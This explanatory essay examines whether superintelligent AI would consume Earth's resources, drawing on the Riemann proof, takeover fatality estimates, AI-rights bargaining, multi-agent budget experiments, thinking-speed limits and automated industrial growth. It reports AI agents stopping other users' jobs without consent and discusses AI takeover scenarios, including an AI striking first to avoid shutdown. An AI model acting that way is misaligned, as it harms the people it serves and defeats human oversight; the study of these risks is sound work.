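In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in the second classic thought experiment. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Unlike the AI in the thought experiment, Claude did not remake the solar system to find the proof.

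Alpöge directed much of the work. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he combined two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressed that the collaboration took months and that nobody had simply typed "Solve Riemann". By contrast, most of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to the coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

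The outcome fits Yudkowsky's condition that the proof must be the machine's final goal, since Claude was working on a problem that a colleague had brought to it. Claude was also not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since it relied on a mathematician for direction. It did not have free use of the planet's resources, and it did not need them because existing computers were enough.

Even the checking ended, though 17 million lines leave plenty of room for doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to compare the theorem in Alpöge's code with the standard statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate programs checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. The communities declared "full confidence" and stopped about a day after starting. They had other things to do with their time,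 unlike Bostrom's agent, which has no goal besides its 32 paperclips and so no reason to stop checking them.

Josh Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is optimistic because superhuman research arrived before any broad desire to act in the world. Alpöge's system kept working on a very hard problem without breaking into anyone's computers to look for the answer. Snider calls the order of events lucky, since AI companies were also trying to build systems that act independently. This case is good evidence for Drexler's view that a system can do research of the highest order as a bounded task, and against the view that so much ability must bring an open-ended goal.

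It is much weaker evidence against the original claim, which assumes such a goal. A system whose final goal was to prove as many theorems as possible would not have finished on 20 November. Yudkowsky, whose reaction is also in Mowshowitz's article, was alarmed. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI.

A commenter on Snider's post thought that current methods produce only a weak kind of good behaviour, which will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong goal that conflicts with it. Alpöge's months with Claude can't settle whether that is true, because both were working toward the same proof.

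## Would other agents prevent the outcome, share in it or hasten it?

People usually imagine the paperclip maximiser acting alone. A real system might share the world with people, governments that run their own AI systems, and other superintelligences. It might buy what it needs from people, leave them alone because that would take few resources, or reach agreements with its rivals. But competition could also push agents to expand, even if none of them has an open-ended goal.

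### A little sunlight

Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would ignore the Earth just because space is so large (*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, 2024). If the system surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of orbiting solar collectors that capture much of the Sun's light, it would have to leave a gap in the swarm to keep the Earth alive.

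By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

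In practice the gap might let through more light than this. The Earth moves, so a fixed gap would have to be a ring along its whole orbit, which would take up at least one part in 23,000 of the sphere. Collectors that turned aside as the Earth passed would lose much less light, but the system would have to keep steering them.

Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, and that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. Another commenter replied that if the system gave its makers an Earth, every earlier generation of AI might ask for one too.

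Yudkowsky's main point holds despite these objections. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A system could keep people alive on a small fraction of that sunlight, but it would have no reason to do so if it had no interest in them, however large the solar system was.

### How much concern would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks complete indifference is unlikely. The world economy produces very roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100. People spend far more than that to protect wild animals they will never see. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be a messy mixture too, partly picked up from human writing and from training that rewards kind behaviour. Training would also put little pressure on the AI to lose a concern that small.

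As with the forest, the system spares the Earth if it values a living Earth more than what it gives up by doing so. If every unit of energy is worth the same to the system, a living Earth only has to be worth more to it than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

Soares answered that there are many ways to care about people, and most of them wouldn't leave people as they are. Humans who liked wolves, for example, bred them into pugs. A system with a faint liking for something about people might design a creature it likes better and give the sunlight to that creature instead. Christiano replied that anyone trying to help a creature that can talk will normally ask what it wants, and will try something else if it objects. This disagreement matters more than the arithmetic, since hardly anyone disputes that sparing people would take very few resources. The exchange made Soares think it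 somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and change them instead of killing them.

A system that cared slightly about people might still kill them because they could build a rival. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that taking people apart could be easier than securing everything against whatever they built next. His argument seems persuasive for a system that has only just gained the upper hand. But once the system ran all the world's industry, it could watch every person with little extra effort, and even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to keep them alive.

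The main sacrifice in keeping people alive would probably be time. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that it would delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. But an impatient system might not accept that delay, and a system with many larger aims might never act on such a small one.

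A delay matters more to a system with rivals, because it could permanently lose part of its share. A system without rivals that paused for a month would reach the same planets a month later. If two systems double their industry every year and one pauses for a month, it will have about 5.6 per cent less than the other for as long as the growth lasts. If they double every month, it will have half as much. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die out after a takeover.

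People could also survive even if the Earth did not stay as it is. Redwood Research notes that a system with only a faint concern for people might boil the oceans but house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. The claim about the environment would then be true even though the prediction of human extinction was false.

Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 85 per cent that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It guesses that a takeover would kill half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. One commenter put the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Both estimates of motive are guesses about systems that nobody has built, and the wide gap between them is a good reason not to rely on either.

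### Could people trade for a living?

People might hope to trade their labor for the sunlight they need. The usual argument relies on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

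The argument from comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, and doesn't cover conquest. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but if it could save five by seizing Sylvania's land, comparative advantage would give it no reason to trade instead.

The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If a machine can do a day's human work for $1, nobody will pay a person more than $1 to do it. The worker and the employer may both still gain from a deal at that wage. But if machines also compete for farmland and this raises the price of a day's food to $5, the worker can't live on it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car. It argues that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

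*AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the more hopeful view. Someone who works on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, so even the most capable workers leave things for others to do. The same applies to AI systems of human ability. This is a good argument while such systems are scarce. Once they can build more of themselves, land, energy and materials run short instead, and people need those too.

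Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But dividends have value only while others respect the shareholder's property, and welfare payments and charity depend on goodwill or political power.

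### Dividing the world by agreement

Even selfish agents may respect each other's property, because fighting destroys resources. Suppose two equally strong agents dispute 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each at least 40.

A much weaker party can also gain from this. If people had a 1 per cent chance of winning the same war, a superintelligence could expect 79.2 units from fighting, so it should accept any peace that left people with less than 20.8. But it gains less from peace if it can win with less destruction. If winning destroyed only 0.1 units, it could expect 98.9 from fighting and would leave people with at most 1.1.

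Agents can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this can happen because each side has a reason to bluff about its strength, and because a side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep the deal later. Rapid growth makes such promises even less credible. An agent whose industry doubles faster than its neighbour's could accept half the world today and take the rest in five years. Its neighbour can foresee this, and may attack while it still has a chance of winning. Superintelligences might overcome this problem by inspecting each other's code, or by jointly building a machine to enforce the deal. People would find it hard to check that such a machine also served their interests.

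In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe people and AI systems with conflicting goals as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. People can shut the AI down or retrain it, so it has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Both sides could then expect to gain more from a long series of trades than from a single attack.

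The proposal makes most sense for early systems, which need human customers, workers and courts. It gives less protection against a system that can make everything people sell. People might keep their property rights after they stop being useful if AI systems held their own wealth under the same laws. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be 80 one day. But a group can uphold property law among its own members while taking from outsiders, as European settlers did when they took land from Native Americans.

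Agents that divided their environment peacefully might change it just as much. If a paperclip maximiser and a machine that calculates pi split the solar system, one half becomes paperclips and the other becomes computers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a coalition of superintelligences that had just divided everything among its members would not want to divide it again with newcomers. People who hoped a balance of power would protect them would have to be in the coalition when it formed.

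Division helps if some member of the coalition values what is already there. An agent that controlled 1 per cent of the Sun's output would have about 22 million times as much light as the Earth intercepts. If it wanted a living Earth, it could trade a small part of its share to the others for the planet. They would have no reason to refuse a good offer, since they would value the Earth only as a source of light and metal. The agent would have to make its offer early, though, because the machines would start on the Earth and might dig up most of it before the agents had much else to trade.

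### How AI agents share a budget today

Models of bargaining usually assume that the parties notice the deal that would benefit them all. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well current AI agents do this by comparing a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models.

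In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. For example, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for 92 jobs that needed 288 million. Each researcher's agent had information about how important that researcher's jobs were, and the score was the value of the completed work.

Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings. On the computing budget, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible score. Teams of agents running the same model reached 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

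Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also took resources from other users by stopping or cutting back their jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because at least one agent was setting priorities.

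In another setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or made a shared booking. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly every run, somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before the message arrived.

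Fairly simple changes helped without altering what the users wanted. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight beat the single agent on the computing budget. Blocking payment until an agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs in the food and booking tests.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar failure in groups of nine agents, which could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. The different numbers probably let otherwise identical agents make different choices.

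This setup doesn't resemble a struggle for the planet, because the agents couldn't build more of themselves and nothing they took in one run made them stronger in the next. Superintelligences would presumably also coordinate much better. If anything, agents that stall would use up a shared resource more slowly than one efficient owner. The finding that carries over best is that agents can each serve their own user faithfully and still produce a bad result for the group. AI systems with different owners could harm a shared planet in the same way, even if none of the systems had an open-ended goal.

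### Growth that nobody has to want

Suppose 999 of a thousand equally sized agents have satiable goals and stay as they are. If the remaining agent doubles in size every year, it will be larger than all the others combined after ten years. Someone who arrived then would mostly see the results of that agent's expansion, even though nearly every agent had modest aims.

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists might leave home with different plans, and many might settle at the first suitable stop, but those at the frontier would descend from the ones who kept moving fastest. Hanson could therefore predict how long frontier colonists would stay at each stop and how many ships they would send out, without knowing what the first colonists wanted.

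However, selection for speed doesn't favour thorough use of resources. A colony that puts everything into its next launch has no time to use up its surroundings, and Hanson's model predicts large regions with vast unused resources. Whether those resources were used later would depend on the agents left behind, which face different pressures from those at the frontier.

Forrest Landry makes a broader argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, about machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves. Such machines will vary, and variants whose effects happen to help them last and spread will become more common. Machines and people are suited to different conditions. For example, making metal and computer chips requires extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, and dry air without oxygen would stop steel from rusting. Over time, selection would push the environment towards what machines need,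 even if every designer had wanted to protect people. Landry holds that no control system could prevent this indefinitely, because it could never track all the machines' effects on the world.

Critics mostly dispute the claim about control. Computers can copy information with almost no errors, and a superintelligence could compare each new machine with the original design and scrap any that differ. The human body does something similar. Any of its trillions of cells could leave more descendants by multiplying freely, yet most people go for decades without cancer. Landry's defenders can answer that bodies eventually fail, and that the argument is about the long run.

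Landry has identified a real pressure, but it could act slowly. Suppose one machine in a million has a variant design that grows at 0.88 a year, while the rest grow at 0.8. The variants would need about 170 years to catch up with the others in number, which would give a superintelligence ample time to notice them. Landry hasn't shown that a capable system would be unable to resist this pressure.

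Rival countries could produce the same effect much sooner. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives an example in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Two countries start with automated economies of equal size, each able to grow at 0.8 a year if it reinvests everything it makes. One does so. The other reinvests half, consumes the rest and grows at 0.4 a year. After two years, the first country's production exceeds the second's by a factor of

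e^(0.8 × 2) / e^(0.4 × 2) = e^0.8 ≈ 2.2

If both kept this up for ten years, the factor would be about 55.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that restraint would be hard to sustain. If one American state banned the robots, their owners would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. An agreement between the two would also have to stop every other country from building or importing the robots. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production, and Binder expects military power to follow. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that twice a rival's economic output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology.

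The country that reinvests half falls behind its rival, but it still grows about 55-fold in ten years, and its people have far more to consume along the way. It has to match its rival only if the rival might attack it or claim resources that it will want later. Secure borders, or weapons that make defence much easier than attack, would let it grow more slowly without much danger. Binder's argument is therefore strongest where there is still unclaimed territory to take, as there would be in space.

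A single dominant agent with a satiable goal could prevent the race by stopping anyone else from expanding. A thousand agents with the same goal might fail to, because each would have to trust the other 999. An agreement among them would need inspectors, who would have less time to find a violation if industry could grow faster. A hidden industry a thousandth the size of everyone else's would catch up after about ten doublings if the others did not grow, so the inspectors would have about ten years to find it at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month.

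## How much time would faster thinking save?

How long rivals or inspectors have to react depends partly on how fast the agent thinks. People often say that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person, which would let it do a person's day of thinking in less than a hundredth of a second. But to remake its surroundings, the agent also has to build things, and faster thinking shortens only part of that work.

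### Where the ten million comes from

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares a neuron, which sends at most about 200 signals a second, with a computer chip, which runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, a rate about ten million times as high.

Both numbers describe the speed of components, and nobody has measured a thought running ten million times faster than a person's. A chip does very little in one cycle, such as adding two numbers, while a neuron may combine signals from thousands of other neurons before it sends its own. If a chip needs k cycles, one after another, to do the work of one neural signal, the advantage shrinks:

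speed-up = 10,000,000 / k

Estimates differ mainly because people assume different values of k. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a thousand consecutive transistor operations per signal. Starting from a slightly slower chip and a slower neuron, they get a machine 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction. The figure covers only the signal itself, not the computation that determines whether a neuron sends one. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, estimated a millionfold speedup in 2011 by assuming that purpose-built chips could do a second's worth of human thinking in about a thousand cycles.

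Heat may limit thinking speed well before the cycle rate does. The brain uses about 20 watts. Hardware that was just as efficient but ran ten million times faster would use 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Spreading the hardware out would make it easier to cool but would slow it down, because signals would have farther to travel and even light covers only 15 centimetres in one cycle of a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second.

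Memory speed is another limit. Each time a language model writes a token, it has to read its weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If it reads 100 billion bytes per token and the memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, it can write at most 80 tokens a second. The chip goes through 25 million cycles for each token. Splitting the model among more chips raises the limit, but the chips then spend time waiting for one another.

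### How fast current models are

In mid-2026, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, which wrote 939 tokens a second, or about 700 English words. That is roughly 280 times as fast as people talk. The next fastest, HyperNova 60B, wrote 436 tokens a second. Neither was among the most capable models. Models also take a moment to start. Ganglani (2026), in *Streaming TTFT Benchmark*, measured 290 milliseconds before the first word from Gemini 4 Argon, which is about as long as a person takes to start replying in conversation.

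Timing finished tasks gives a better comparison than counting words. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 robot dog programming tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees had tried in 2025. Claude took just under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera. The team that used an older Claude model took 181 minutes and the team without Claude took 361, so Claude Opus 4.7 was about 19 times faster than the first team and 38 times faster than the second.

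Claude failed at the last task, writing a program to make the robot knock a beach ball back to its starting point. Claude got the robot behind the ball but controlled it poorly. The employees' programs had failed too, although people could do the task by hand with a controller after some practice.

A machine can save time by starting work sooner as well as by thinking faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a chemical analysis that Claude wrote up within 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. By that comparison, Claude was about 230 times faster. But a chemist needs only 30 to 60 minutes for each sample, so Claude was perhaps twice as fast at the work itself. For most of the four days, the sample presumably waited for someone to get to it.

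AI companies can also run more copies of a model, which is different from raising its serial speed, the rate at which a single line of thought runs. A hundred copies can check a hundred programs as quickly as one mind running a hundred times faster. But if each step of an argument depends on the one before, only the faster mind finishes much sooner.

So far, companies have made heavy use of copies. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. The company also announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. As many as 10,000 agents had worked on the proof.

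### People who look like plants

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses speed to explain why AI could be dangerous. Critch found that when people hear one story of how AI might cause a disaster, they think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. Critch therefore shows them a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, who hardly seem to move, and asks them to imagine AI systems deciding and acting ten million times faster than people for a year. To such systems, people would be almost motionless objects, like plants or rocks, and a possible source of carbon. One commenter estimated that the film slows the scene by a factor of only about 26.

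Other commenters objected that Critch had sped up the actions along with the decisions. A faster computer doesn't make the motor it controls turn faster. The kinetic energy of an object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, and an ordinary drone couldn't survive the attempt. A plan that relies on persuading people is also limited by how long they take to listen and decide.

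Defenders replied that speed is still a large advantage. A fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. It could check every sentence before saying it, and earn money by doing a thousand jobs. One commenter compared people facing such a mind to a country at war that can act on only four days a year.

The replies are right that faster thinking would save time in negotiations, markets and computer networks, where most of the delay comes from people deciding what to do, but the objection still holds for factories. An agent that thinks fast could therefore gain control of existing machines much sooner than it could build new ones.

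### A ten-year project

Suppose people would need ten years to develop a new kind of factory: six years of thinking, and four of building and testing. An agent that thinks s times faster, but builds and tests at the same rate, needs

T = 6/s + 4 years

At ten times human speed, the project takes 4.6 years, and at a hundred times it takes 4.06. At ten million times, the six years of thinking take 19 seconds, but the rest of the project still takes four years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 19 seconds. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

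The exact speed of thought therefore matters little here. If the speedup were 10,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold, the thinking would still take just over five hours. The share of the project spent thinking matters much more. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 per cent.

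To finish in less than four years, the agent has to change the building and testing.

A superintelligent system could replace some tests with simulations. DeBardeleben points out that a good simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone builds them, but that its accuracy depends on measurements of the real world. If nobody has made those measurements, the system can't get them by reasoning. It could rely on centuries of data about steel to design a bridge, but it might have to test a new material before designing a machine from it.

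The agent could also run tests side by side. Suppose the four years consist of eight six-month tests. If the tests are independent, the agent can run them all at once and finish in six months. If each result determines the next test, it can still finish in six months by starting every test it might need at the beginning. With two possible results per test, it would need one version of the first test, two of the second, four of the third and so on, or 255 in all, which would take about 32 times as much equipment. This doesn't work if a test needs something that the previous one produces, such as a grown plant or a finished engine.

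The remaining option is to redesign the machines that do the building and testing. Blekhman describes Capable, a startup that announced a laboratory able to go from a drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules was for AI drug design. The others included rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice.

Fast thinking and fast testing are worth more together than separately. If the agent cuts the four years of testing to six months but thinks at human speed, the project takes six and a half years. If it thinks almost instantly but tests at the old rate, the project takes four years. With both, the project takes six months.

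Better thinking can also reduce the number of tests. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. Doubling the success rate from 12.5 to 25 per cent halves the average number of designs a laboratory has to make to get ten that work, from 80 to 40. An agent that could think a thousand times longer than people about what to test, and still finish in an afternoon, might reduce the number much further.

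### Where research gets stuck now

Scientists who use AI already report that testing is holding them back. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Most of them put the time back into research. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

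Checking the AI's work also takes time. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saved seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

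Fields that need no laboratory are moving faster. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says that computational fields can do all their work, including the tests, inside a computer. DeBardeleben gives the example of a table that mathematicians keep of the largest known networks in which no point has more than a certain number of links and any two points are within a certain number of steps. By 7 October 2026, researchers had broken records 192 times that year, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can search for such networks, though DeBardeleben doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

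Even in mathematics, faster thinking can create a backlog of results to check. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts in October. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful service for individual users. The Lean software can check the proofs the model wrote in formal code, but experts have to read the rest.

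Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates that if AI did all the non-physical work in science, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing, but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work (reported by Radar Digital in *Anthropic*, 2026). The ten-year project has the same share of physical work and could go at most 2.5 times faster. Anthropic's figure is for the output of a whole field on a fixed budget, so the two aren't directly comparable, but both are small compared with ten million. The same model predicts that current AI could roughly double output in computing and raise it by about 40 per cent in chemistry.

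Many scientists expect more than this from AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, asked users of a ChatGPT plan for researchers to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the 250 who answered expected AI to save at least three years, and 21.6 per cent expected it to save seven to ten. If 40 per cent of the work is physical, faster thinking can save at most six of the ten years, so those who expected seven or more must either expect AI to shorten the experiments too or work in fields that need few of them. The respondents had all applied for the plan, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

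All this evidence comes from laboratories that were built for people and still depend on them. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that real laboratories can mostly automate only some kinds of chemistry and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. The evidence therefore shows what happens when thinking gets faster but laboratories stay much the same. A superintelligence would have good reason to rebuild the laboratories early, and after that it would have to wait for machines instead of technicians.

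### The world at a ten-millionth of its speed

An agent that thought ten million times faster than a person would find everything else extremely slow. Subjective time here means the time a person would need to do the same thinking.

| Event | Clock time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| A signal travels to the far side of the Earth at the speed of light | 0.07 seconds | about a week |
| A robot arm picks up a bolt | 1 second | about 4 months |
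| Sunlight reaches the Earth | 8.3 minutes | about 158 years |
| Concrete reaches its full design strength | 28 days | about 770,000 years |

To an agent that thinks ten million times faster than a human, light would seem to travel at 30 metres a second, about as fast as a car on a motorway. Two copies of the agent on opposite sides of the planet could each do two weeks' thinking while waiting for a reply from the other, so they would act more like two separate agents than one mind.

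Cannell thinks that communication delays would shape what fast minds do. At a million times human speed, a message across the world would take as long, relative to thought, as it did before the telegraph. Groups of minds would develop new ideas faster than they could share them and would drift apart, as languages did when people spread across continents. Cannell therefore doubts that one agent or government could keep the world unified at very high speeds, which would weaken Bostrom's assumption of a singleton. However, copies that needed to agree could slow down while they exchanged messages.

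Cannell also suggests that fast minds would put their resources into smaller and faster computers at home instead of expanding into space, because the faster a mind runs, the more thinking it could do while it waited for a spaceship to arrive. A trip to the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 400 million subjective years.

This would follow if the agent's impatience increased in proportion to its thinking speed. Suppose it values results 1 per cent less for each subjective year of delay. Their value then halves every 69 subjective years, or 3.6 minutes of clock time. Such an agent wouldn't build spaceships or even factories, because no factory produces enough within minutes to be worth building.

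Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that longer subjective lives would offset the wait. If the agent's hardware lasts 80 years, it lives for 800 million subjective years, and a 40-year journey takes half its life, as it would for a person. Another commenter thought that an agent's discount rate would depend on how long it expected to last and how far ahead it could predict, not on how fast it thought.

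A given space can also hold only so much computing, so a mind focused on its own thinking would eventually want more matter. If there were many such minds, expansion would start even if only one of them sought resources elsewhere.

These replies seem stronger than the suggestion, at least for an agent with an open-ended goal. A paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally, regardless of when it is made, loses nothing by its own standards if the wait feels long. It could switch off most of its computers while the concrete sets, or use the 770,000 years to plan the next factory.

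## How fast could automated industry grow on Earth?

An agent that has finished its plans still has to wait for machines to build more machines. Today a shortage of workers limits how fast industry can grow, because a second factory is of little use without people to staff it. A self-replicating industry, in which machines and factories together build more of themselves without human labour, would not have that limit.

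Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast automated industry could grow. Part 1 of the series assumes that robots and computers take over every job and that nothing else about production changes. A steel mill, for example, still needs as much ore, coal and electricity per tonne as it does now.

### A two-sector economy

The method is easiest to see in an imaginary economy with one kind of machine and one material, steel. Each year, a machine in the steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel, a machine in the workshop uses 10 tonnes to build one new machine, and one machine in 15 wears out.

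Each new machine therefore takes 1.5 machine-years of work, one in the workshop and half in the mill. If the economy does nothing but build machines, each machine adds 1/1.5, or about 0.67, new ones a year. Subtracting the 0.07 that wear out leaves a growth rate of 0.6 a year, so the number of machines doubles every 0.69/0.6 years, or about 14 months.

The economy grows this fast only if its machines are split in the right proportion between the mill and the workshop. With 90 machines, 30 in the mill can supply 60 in the workshop, which build 60 new machines in the first year while 6 wear out, for a net gain of 54. If 60 machines were stuck in the mill and only 30 were in the workshop, the net gain would be just 24, and three quarters of the steel would go unused.

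John von Neumann showed how to find the best mix, and the growth rate that goes with it, for an economy with any number of goods. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder calculates it for 398 American industries using the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, and A gives the supplies each industry uses up per dollar of output. B gives the buildings and equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and D gives the yearly cost of replacing what wears out. All output goes to supplies, replacements or new capacity. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate, g. Industries that need less capital per dollar of output can build another set of factories sooner.

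The numbers for A come from input-output tables, which the US government compiles by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables cover 2017.

The results describe physical output, measured in units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, rather than gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces. Binder does not convert between the two, because prices would change drastically if machines made everything.

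### What the tables imply

The table below starts with free labour and adds one complication per row. It assumes plants run day and night except for maintenance and similar pauses.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
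| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Replacing workers makes little difference to growth because robots would be cheap compared with what they produce. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works almost constantly at a job that pays people $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Computing costs are less certain because estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain vary by a factor of ten thousand. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But by the figures in Part 1, that rise would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthen the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen.

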